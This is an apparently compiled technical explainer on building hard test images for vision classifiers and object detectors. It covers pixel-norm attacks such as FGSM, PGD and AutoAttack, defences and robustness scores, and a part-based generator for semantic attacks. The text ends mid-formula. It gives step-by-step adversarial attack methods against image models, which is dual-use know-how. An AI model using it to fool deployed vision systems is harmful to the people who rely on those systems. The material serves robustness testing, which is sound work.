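# Generating realistic hard test images for vision models: semantic and pixel-norm adversarial examples compared

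## What counts as a hard test image, and how the search for one is limited

A hard test image for a computer vision model is one that the model gets wrong but people still recognise correctly. Testers want such images because a model can score well on an ordinary test set and still miss a car in an unusual colour. They can search existing photographs, or run a program that alters or generates an image and keeps adjusting it until the model fails. Researchers call the resulting image an adversarial example and the model under test the target model. The search needs a limit, because a program that could change the pixels freely could turn the car into a bus, and "bus" would then be the correct answer. A pixel-norm attack keeps the altered image's pixel values within a fixed distance ε of those of a real image. A semantic attack allows visible changes, such as a new colour, material or background,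 provided that the true label stays the same.

The target model is usually a classifier or an object detector. A classifier gives a whole image one label from a fixed list, along with a confidence, and testers score it by accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence. The standard score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps a human-drawn box enough, often by at least 50%. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The tester lowers the confidence cut-off step by step and plots precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found). The area under that curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean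 over all classes.

### What a fixed test set leaves out

A classifier with 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images gives the tester 500 errors to study. Those errors depend on what the sample contains, and rare conditions hardly appear in it. The test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare classifiers, also tend to be simple, clear close-ups. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) add in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that a model can classify many such images correctly through shortcuts, such as labelling an image "cow" because it contains green pasture.

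"Natural Adversarial Examples" introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 real, unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. The researchers downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each. They kept a picture only if both versions got every crop wrong and gave the correct class no more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion between classes, so that a few common mistakes would not fill the set, and chose the final images by eye. For dragonflies, the classifier filter reduced 81,413 downloads to 8,925, and the cap on confusions reduced those to 1,452. The researchers picked 80 of these and could have picked hundreds more if they had had time.

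The manual work on ImageNet-A and a companion set took graduate students several months. Many photographs show more than one class of object, so the students had to memorise the class list to make sure each image had only one right answer. DenseNet-121, a classifier of the period, scored about 2% on the resulting images, while the students got an estimated 90% right. Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on usual ImageNet pictures of the same classes. These networks are now old, so the scores should not be read as describing current models.

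Hard photographs are slow to find, and they don't show why the model failed. A hard photograph differs from an easy one in pose, light, background and colour all at once, so the tester has to guess which difference caused the error. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example with a clearer cause: a classifier was confident that a picture showed a banana, but gave the right label after they changed the colours. One picture cannot show how common colour errors are, but testers hope to use generated images to apply the same method on a large scale, changing one property and leaving the rest alone.

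### How a program searches

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise or fall with a slight increase in each quantity it depends on. Training uses the gradient to adjust the model's weights so that the loss goes down. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image so that the loss goes up. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual pixel-norm attack, repeats this adjustment many times while keeping the total change to the image within the limit ε. A tester has white-box access if they can read the model's weights and gradients, and black-box access if they can only submit images and see its outputs.

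The search can also adjust the input of a generator, a learned model that makes images, instead of changing pixels directly. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to turn vectors of random numbers into images that fool a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its developers added to images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in small steps, often guided by a text description.

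A generator makes an image from a vector called a latent code. A small change to the code can alter thousands of pixels coherently, for example by making a person's hair darker. If the generator is good, a search over latent codes therefore stays among images that look more or less like photographs. Most small changes made directly to the pixels only add noise.

### Two formal definitions

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, state the difference between the two searches as a difference between two sets of images. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people. An oracle o, which stands for human judgement, gives each image in O its true label. The target model f gives a label to any image at all. T is a set of real images with known labels, normally the test set. A perturbation-based adversarial example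 is then any member of

Aₚ = { x ∈ O : some x′ ∈ T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

In words, there is a real image x′ that the model labels correctly, x lies within distance ε of it, people give both images the same label, and the model gets x wrong. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of the simpler set

Aᵤ = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

Aₚ is a subset of Aᵤ, because every x in Aₚ belongs to O and satisfies o(x) ≠ f(x), which is all that Aᵤ requires. Aᵤ also contains images outside Aₚ, such as a generated picture of a car that resembles no photograph in T and that the model classifies as a boat. An ImageNet-A dragonfly is another example, unless T contains a near copy that the model classifies correctly. Taken literally, the definition of Aᵤ includes every ordinary test error, even if nobody searched for it. Most researchers use "unrestricted adversarial example"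 more narrowly, for images found by a search with no pixel-norm limit. Semantic adversarial examples are the main kind.

The distance condition in Aₚ saves a lot of human labour because, if ε is small enough, x must show what x′ shows and can take its known label without anyone looking at x. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe this as a mechanism for propagating labels, and recall that the researchers who introduced the setting meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate.

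Without the distance condition, people have to judge what each image shows, so "the oracle" becomes a group of people with a rule for agreement. Song and colleagues showed each generated image to five crowd workers and took the majority label. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers submit pictures of birds or bicycles, and a picture counts only if all the judges agree on what it shows. An image that three out of five people call a bird would pass the majority rule but fail the unanimous one, so the number of successful attacks depends partly on the rule.

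### Why pixel distance does not track meaning

The usual distances are the Lₚ norms,

‖x − x′‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where i runs over the pixel values. L₂ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and L₀ is the number of pixels that differ.

Suppose a car door in a photograph has a red value of 90 on the standard scale from 0 to 255, and a tester repaints the door, raising the value to 150. The L∞ distance is 60/255. A limit of 8/255 would allow only red values between 82 and 98, so the change is 7.5 times the limit, even though the image still shows a car.

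L₂ distance does no better here. If the door covers 100 by 100 pixels and repainting it changes 10,000 values by 60/255 each, the L₂ distance is √10,000 × 60/255, or about 23.5. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an L₂ distance of 19. Repainting the door is therefore a larger change in L₂ than replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple.

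Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small norm of the difference between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. Slight shifts and rotations show that it is not necessary. In two 32-by-32-pixel images that earlier researchers had slightly shifted and rotated, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 stored values differed from the original, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. To show that a small norm is not sufficient, Sharif and colleagues altered about 4% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, a budget comparable to that of an earlier attack. People then classified the results correctly only 3% of the time. Sharif and colleagues designed those changes to mislead people, and they note that attacks within the same budget can still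 produce images that people read correctly, but the budget does not guarantee this.

A model trained to ignore all changes within ε can ignore changes that alter what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was mathematically certified to keep its answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then made changes within that limit that, to human judges, turned one digit into another. On the versions made by hand, the classifier agreed with people in only 12% of cases, because it kept its answer, as certified, when the digit changed. The images were tiny and grey, and 0.4 is a very large ε. Tramèr and colleagues chose them because strong robustness to pixel changes was not then attainable on other image sets.

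A better distance could repair the definition in principle, but an ideal one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, a tester could label any new image by finding the nearest of a set of labelled examples, one per class, and would have little need of the target model. Imperfect distances can still help. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits the search by LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on the two images, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A distance of this kind follows perception better than a pixel norm, but it still measures how similar two images look, so changing a car from red to green increases the distance even though the class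 stays the same.

### A stricter definition, and what a tester can drop from it

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for human studies of adversarial images, define unrestricted adversarial examples more tightly. They start from a real image x with exactly one correct label, which the model gets right, and apply a transformation that no pixel norm defines. The result x′ has to satisfy three conditions:

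- Semantic preservation: the label that people most often give to x′ is the one they most often give to x.
- Attack success: the model gives x′ a different label from the one people give it.
- Δ-imperceptibility: people rate how modified an image looks, and the average ratings of x′ and x differ by no more than a tolerance Δ, which the study sets at 0.2.

This definition excludes pixel-norm attacks and images made from scratch, which have no original to compare with. Because the model must get x right, an attacker can't claim success with an image the model already got wrong. The imperceptibility condition is hard to meet, and all six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested failed it.

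A tester who wants to know whether a detector can recognize a purple van needs both semantic preservation and attack success, because without either one there is no real failure. Imperceptibility matters when the image has to deceive someone, such as a guard or a content moderator. In a laboratory it doesn't have to, so the tester may be content for people to notice the purple. The image's appearance still matters, because if the repainting leaves smears around the wheels, the model may have failed because of the smears, and the result would reveal little about purple vans. Fazlija and colleagues measure their ratings against the collection that the original images came from, flaws included. A tester can use a weaker version of that standard and require that the image pass as one the model could receive in use.

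### Three purposes, three tests

The purpose of a test determines which conditions belong in the definition of a hard test image. In security work, the limit on the search should match what a real attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five such limits and looked for a realistic case of each.

| Limit | What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image with changes no one can detect | None that they found compelling |
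| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that must slip past a copyright filter and stay watchable |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input | A disguised face that guards take for an ordinary one |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam in the form of an image |
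| Unconstrained input | Anything | A face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Repainting a given car falls under content preservation, while generating a new car falls under the content constraint. The pixel-norm setting comes closest to the indistinguishable case, for which Gilmer and colleagues had no good example. They discuss the popular illustration of a stop sign subtly changed to fool a self-driving car, and point out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Their argument is only about security, and they accept that small perturbations may be worth studying for other reasons.

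One reason to search for hard test images is to find a model's weaknesses before deployment. The tester owns the model, can use its gradients freely and need not imitate an attacker. The failures found should be valid and varied, and should point to a cause someone can fix. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, reports that adversarial inputs are widely used to test autonomous driving systems. More recent work includes *SeFaR* (2026), on robustness testing that accounts for semantic features, and *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026). A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the model is robust, because a better search may find some. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than first reported.

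A search for hard images does not measure how often a model will fail in use. Gilmer and colleagues note that error on a test set is the best unbiased estimate of the error rate on the distribution the set came from. A search produces a biased sample because it looks for the worst images. An attack success rate of 80% means that the search found a failure in 80% of its attempts, and the model's error rate on the road can be far lower. On one synthetic dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below one in a hundred million.

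Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, dissents in the same paper, arguing that an ordinary test set may not resemble the conditions of use either, since they sometimes include an attacker. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, the expected error is (1 − p) times the ordinary error plus p times the error under attack. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a model trained to resist a particular pixel-norm attack was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using that method were present at least 7.1% of the time. To use the formula, a tester must estimate p from something other than a collection of adversarial examples.

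## Running a pixel-norm attack as the baseline

A pixel-norm attack is a good baseline for a semantic attack because it needs no generator and has standard settings, so a tester can compare the result with published scores. The tester first chooses a norm and a value of ε. If x is the original image and every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, the search may use any image z in the set

B = { z ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ : ‖z − x‖ₚ ≤ ε },

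where d is the number of stored values. Researchers call this set the ε-ball around x. An L∞ limit lets every value move, each by at most ε. An L₂ limit sets a total budget, which the attack can concentrate on a few pixels or spread over all of them. An L₀ limit caps the number of pixels that change and lets each of those change by any amount.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tests models at limits on perturbation size that have become customary. For CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the limits are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L₂. For ImageNet, they are 4/255 in L∞ and 3 in L₂. An L₂ budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 2.3/255.

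### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are w and the attack adds η to the image, the score changes by w·η. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the score rises most when the attack adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so η = ε·sign(w). With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score rises by εmn. Reversing every sign in η lowers it by the same amount.

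A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. With a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and ε = 8/255, the attack shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7, though no pixel changes visibly. If the model converts a score s into a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and gives the right class a score of 2, the attack lowers the model's confidence in that class from 88% to about 6%.

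Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the individual changes mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.001 in size and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the typical shift is about 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from the attack.

Researchers dispute how far this explains the failures of neural networks. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that common networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked this by finding the regions of input space where a network is exactly linear. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic still shows that many small changes can add up to a large one, but a tester shouldn't expect a single straight step to find the worst image in the ball.

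### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, takes that single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, θ the model's weights and y the true label. The gradient ∇ₓJ replaces the w of the linear case, and one backward pass computes it. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of one network of the time to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

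PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an L∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each value of x, and clip the result to the valid range. This gives the starting point x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xᵏ.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the ball: any value that has moved more than ε from the original returns to the nearest allowed value, and any value below 0 or above 1 returns to the valid range.
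5. Repeat from step 2 until the model fails or the steps run out.
6. If the model has not failed, start again from another random point.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula, with Π for the projection:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵏ, y)) ).

For example, suppose a pixel has a red value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive, it moves to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the other pixels have changed enough to make the gradient negative, the next step takes it to 106. FGSM would have moved it by the full 8 using only the first gradient.

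For an L₂ limit, the attack divides the gradient by its L₂ length before taking the step. If the total change then exceeds the limit, the projection scales it down to fit. An L₀ attack is more complicated because it must also select which pixels to change. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, defaults to 100 PGD steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255.

The usual metric is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. Any attack can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

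### Adapting the attack to a detector

When PGD attacks a classifier, it raises a single loss. A detector proposes many candidate boxes, and its training loss usually combines errors in each box's position, in whether the box contains an object, and in the object's class. The tester picks the terms that match the failure of interest. To make a car disappear, the attack lowers the object confidence of every candidate box that overlaps the car. If it lowered only the most confident box, a near-duplicate that the detector normally discards would take its place. To make the detector give the car any wrong label, the attack raises the class term for those boxes. To make the detector label the car "boat", the attack instead lowers the class term computed with "boat" as the label.

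Raising the whole training loss is simpler, but the attack may then use its perturbation budget to add false boxes in the sky, which can lower mAP while the detector still finds the car. The attack should compute whichever loss terms the tester chooses before the detector discards duplicate boxes, since that step only keeps or drops boxes and gives little useful gradient.

The tester also decides which pixels may change. To attack one object, the tester multiplies the random start and every step by a mask M, which is 1 inside the object's box and 0 elsewhere. This weakens the attack a good deal: a car that fills 56 by 56 pixels of a 224-by-224 image covers a sixteenth of it, and in the linear example the possible shift falls from 4.7 to 0.3. An attack on the whole image is stronger, but it may succeed by changing the road or the sky, so the masked version is the fairer comparison for a semantic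 attack that only repaints the car.

### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

The simplest mistake is to stop too early. With a step of ε/10, five steps from the original image cover at most half of the allowed distance. But more steps don't always help. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations, often well below the loss a better search would reach, so they warn against judging an attack by its number of steps.

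Masked gradients are harder to notice. Adversarial examples exist nearby, but the gradient is zero or doesn't lead to them. This can happen just because the model's scores are large. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. If the true class leads the only other class by 200 points, the other class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing both scores by 100 doesn't change the model's answers, but it raises the other class's probability to 12%, so the gradient is no longer zero.

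Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. It classified 81.30% of ordinary test images correctly, and a strong attack on cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%. A set of four attacks lowered its accuracy to 40.22%.

Relying on one attack is risky even when that attack has a good record. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, found no failures in one network that Croce and Hein tested. Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, reduced the same network's accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. But Square Attack was the weaker attack on a defended classifier in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which kept 88.8% accuracy under it and less than 1% under an improved form of PGD. PGD needs the model's weights, so a tester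 without access to them might have called that classifier robust.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the tester to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and halts at set checkpoints to review progress. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and goes back to the best image so far. One version raises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to withstand the scaling problem, the difference of logits ratio:

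DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Dividing every score by 100 does not change the ratio. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. Its remaining attacks are FAB, which also targets nine classes, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. One digit classifier's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

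"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" presents AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and later results show that other attacks can lower a model's robust accuracy further. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists the network on which FAB failed at 18.50% under AutoAttack, but at 7.40% after an attack with more restarts of Square Attack. Another entry adds a filtering step to an already trained model. Its 75.28% under AutoAttack would put it first on CIFAR-10, but an attack adapted to the filter reduces that to 73.10%, which puts it second.

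AutoAttack works on a classifier's class scores, so it can't be used on a detector without changes. A tester can follow the same principle by running attacks with several losses and restarts, plus at least one attack that uses no gradients, and counting an object as safe only if every attack fails.

### Training against the attack, and proving that none exists

Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns. For each batch of images, an inner search looks for the change δ within ε that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images:

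min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The changed image keeps the label of the original. Goodfellow and his co-authors used FGSM for the inner search and gave equal weight to the changed and unchanged images, which reduced one network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. PGD has since become the usual inner search. It slows training because each weight update needs several extra gradients. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and found that adversarial training also substantially reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

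A certified defence comes with a proof that no image in the ball changes the model's answer. In the linear example, the proof is that no attack can lower the score by more than 4.7, so any image with a score above 4.7 is safe. For a neural network, a verifier can calculate the range of values each unit could take over the ball and check that the true class scores highest even in the worst combination. These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so a verifier may fail to prove that a safe image is safe. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of validation images for which the proof succeeds. True robust accuracy lies between that figure and the accuracy under attack. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known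 to within 0.4 percentage points. Its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%. Certified training still deals mostly with small networks and images. The 2026 paper uses a seven-layer network and, on its largest images, a limit of 1/255.

### Current scores

The CIFAR-10 figures below come from RobustBench as it stood in April 2026, and the ImageNet ranges from *VanillaBench*. All are for L∞ attacks.

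| Test | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Adversarial training with PGD, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Highest-ranked model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Range over robust models | 50–84% | 26–64% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model with an extra 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. On ImageNet, Wang (2024) reported 71.0% accuracy under an L∞ AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, which is above the range in *VanillaBench*.

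A robust accuracy figure means little without its perturbation limit, ε. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD training had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at ε = 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

### What the limit provides, and where it fails

A pixel-norm limit lets the tester presume that every altered image keeps its original label. The search also takes little computation, because each step of PGD needs one forward and one backward pass through the target model, and the L∞ projection is just clipping. The limit also defines an exact set of images that a proof can cover, while nobody has a comparably exact definition of "all realistic pictures of a car".

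All of this assumes that every image in the ball has the same true label. Tramèr and colleagues, who changed the true class of digits without changing a certified classifier's prediction, also tested how easily a program could find such changes. For each of 100 handwritten digits, the program looked for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used that image to build an altered version within the limit. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 21 of the 100 images at ε = 0.3 and for 37 at ε = 0.4. Under an L₀ limit, they did so for 55 images, and the successful changes affected about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

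On the 100 images at ε = 0.4, the certified classifier matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time, so an automatic score based on the original labels would have missed the problem. Robust models also did worse than an undefended one on the images whose label had changed. At ε = 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people on 51% of these images, while one of the models built to resist pixel changes agreed on 8%.

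These were digits with very large limits, but newer evidence suggests that even the usual 8/255 can change what a photograph shows. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the AutoAttack images that fooled their best CIFAR-10 model. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. Their scaling laws predict about the same ceiling for models. Some of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 may therefore be images that a model is right to relabel, so a tester should have people check a sample of the failures even at the standard limit.

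A smaller ε reduces this problem but excludes more of the changes that don't affect the label. The repainted car door needs an ε of 60/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 32/255 were enough to gradually turn CIFAR-10 images of one class into another. A ball large enough to include the repainted door would therefore also contain images of other things, and a model that gave the same answer throughout the ball would misclassify them.

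## Building a generator that separates shape from appearance

Repainting a car door changes an image far more than any usable pixel-norm limit allows, so a semantic attack needs another way to keep the true label fixed. It can search the outputs of a generator that keeps an object's shape fixed and changes only its appearance. Shape means the object's outline, pose and layout of parts, while appearance means its colour, texture and material. Disentanglement is the degree to which changing one input to the generator changes only one property of the image.

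Without this separation, a small step in a latent code may turn a brown cow black and also lower its head. If the target model classifies the result as a horse, the tester can't tell which change was responsible. Pose alone can cause errors. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use 3D graphics, describes an experiment in which Inception-v3, an older classifier, misclassified objects in 97% of possible poses, although it classified the same objects correctly in their usual pose. If shape and scene stay fixed, the tester can rule out pose and look for the cause in the new appearance.

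A fixed pose also keeps the edited object plausible in its scene. If a cow on a slope has its feet on the ground and its back legs behind a fence, changing its coat affects neither. Shetty, Fritz and Schiele built a generator on this principle to test an object detector in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (2020). They kept pose fixed because changing it realistically requires reasoning about the object and its surroundings together. Their design builds on a part-based model from 2019.

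### Learning parts without labels

*Unsupervised Part-Based Disentangling of Object Shape and Appearance* (Lorenz, Bereska et al., 2019) trains a model on unlabelled pictures of one kind of object, such as birds or people. The model divides the object into parts. For each part i, it produces an activation map σᵢ, which gives the part's location, and an appearance vector αᵢ, which encodes the part's colour and texture.

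Nobody tells the model what the parts are. It has to find parts that satisfy three conditions, where s is a warp of the image x and a is a change in its brightness, contrast and hue:

- αᵢ(x ∘ s) = αᵢ(x): warping the object leaves the appearance code unchanged.
- σᵢ(a(x)) = σᵢ(x): recolouring the object leaves the part's location unchanged.
- σᵢ(x ∘ s) = σᵢ(x) ∘ s: when the object warps, the part's map warps with it.

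For each training picture, a program makes a recoloured copy and a warped copy. A decoder, the network that produces the output image, receives the maps from the recoloured copy and the appearance codes from the warped copy, and must reproduce the original. Only the recoloured copy keeps the original shape, and only the warped copy keeps the original colours, so the decoder does best when the maps supply the shape and the codes supply the appearance. A second loss enforces the third condition. It compares only the centre and spread of each map, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison tended to produce maps that were uniform across the whole image.

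A full-size map could still hide a good deal of the photograph. Lorenz and colleagues therefore replace each map with a soft ellipse before the decoder receives it. At position u, the ellipse has the value

σ̃ᵢ(u) = 1 / (1 + (u − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (u − μᵢ)),

where μᵢ is the map's centre and Σᵢ its covariance, which sets the width, height and tilt. Researchers usually call such blobs Gaussian parts, though this formula falls off more slowly than a true Gaussian. Each blob takes only five numbers, two for the centre and three for the covariance, which leaves little room for colour. The parts do follow the object: on a set of bird photographs, a linear fit from the blob centres predicted landmarks that people had marked, with an average error of 3.91% of the image's edge length.

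### The synthesizer of Shetty and colleagues

Shetty and his co-authors wanted one model for the 80 object classes in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. Their synthesizer replaces the blobs with a part map, a set of masks that say where each part lies and carry no colour of their own. To give object x the appearance of object y, it works as follows:

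1. A shape encoder turns x into a part map Ωₓ.
2. An appearance encoder turns y into a set of appearance codes V_y, one for each part.
3. A decoder G combines them into a new picture, G(Ωₓ, V_y), and a mask marking the object's outline.

Shetty, Fritz and Schiele report in their *Supplementary Material* that the generator's input is a 128-by-128-pixel crop of one object. The part map has 64 by 64 positions and 15 parts, and each appearance code has 256 numbers. They also tried 4, 8 and 32 parts. The model worked well with 8 or 15 parts, though 15 gave better images and 8 gave slightly smoother changes between two appearances.

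The shape encoder first shrinks the crop to an 8-by-8 grid of features and adds the class label. It then enlarges the grid and gives every part k a score Z at every position (i, j). A softmax turns the scores at each position into probabilities:

P_kij = exp(Z_kij) / Σₗ exp(Z_lij).

With only three parts and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The encoder then draws one part at random for each position, using those probabilities, and sets that part's mask to 1 there and all the others to 0. Without this draw, the network could store shading in the decimals of P. A random draw has no useful gradient, so the synthesizer uses an approximation called Gumbel-softmax. This method adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the log-probabilities and picks the largest result, which selects each part with its assigned probability. To compute gradients, it replaces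 the pick with a smooth function that gives nearly the same answer.

The appearance encoder produces a vector A of 256 numbers at every position and averages these vectors over each part:

V_k = Σᵢⱼ P_kij Aᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ P_kij.

Shetty and colleagues call this an average but print only the numerator, while Lorenz's version includes the denominator. The denominator is worth including when rebuilding the model, because without it larger parts would tend to get larger codes, which would then carry information about shape. Averaging removes most information about position. The 15 codes, 3,840 numbers in all, can record that the side of a van is striped but have little capacity to record where each stripe goes, so the synthesizer is poorly suited to testing a particular logo or piece of lettering.

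The decoder copies each code to the positions of its part, which gives a map Ãᵢⱼ = Σ_k Ω_kij V_k. It starts from a 4-by-4 version of the part map and the class label, and builds up to a 128-by-128 image in stages. At each stage, a spatially adaptive normalisation layer rescales the decoder's features h:

h′ᵢⱼ = γ(Ãᵢⱼ) · (hᵢⱼ − m) / s + β(Ãᵢⱼ).

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a feature over the image, and γ and β are learned functions of the appearance code at that position, so a wheel and a door can receive different adjustments at every resolution. Shetty and his co-authors found that this preserved small details better than supplying the codes only at the first layer, and they describe it as key to generating good images on a dataset as varied as COCO.

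### What each training loss prevents

The basic loss is the reconstruction error |x − G(Ωₓ, Vₓ)|, the difference between an object and the decoder's copy of it. A separate term compares the copy's mask with the annotated outline. Together they push the encoders to keep the information the decoder needs, but not to separate shape from appearance. For example, the appearance codes could store the object's pose, and the copy would still be good.

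To prevent this, training also uses T(x), a copy of x with a simple geometric change such as a shift or a rotation. The decoder has to produce T(x) from the part map of T(x) and the appearance codes of x. Any pose stored in those codes would be wrong for T(x) and would raise the error.

These pairs always show the same object, but an attack gives an object the appearance of other objects. Training therefore also generates a hybrid, G(Ω_y, Vₓ), which combines the shape of y, a random object of the same class, with the appearance of x. There is no photograph of the hybrid to compare it with, so a discriminator network, as in a GAN, classifies it as real or generated. The discriminator also sharpens ordinary reconstructions, since a loss on pixel differences alone tends to produce blurred images.

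A hybrid could look real and still have the wrong colours. The decoder might ignore the codes of a green car x and produce a grey one, because grey cars are common. The cycle loss penalises this by encoding the hybrid to get codes Vₓᵧ and using them to rebuild x in its own shape. The error |x − G(Ωₓ, Vₓᵧ)| is large if the hybrid lost the green.

Two further losses act on the codes and part maps directly:

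Lₐ = ‖Vₓ − V_T(x)‖ + ‖Vₓ − Vₓᵧ‖ and Lₚ = −P_T(x) log T(Pₓ).

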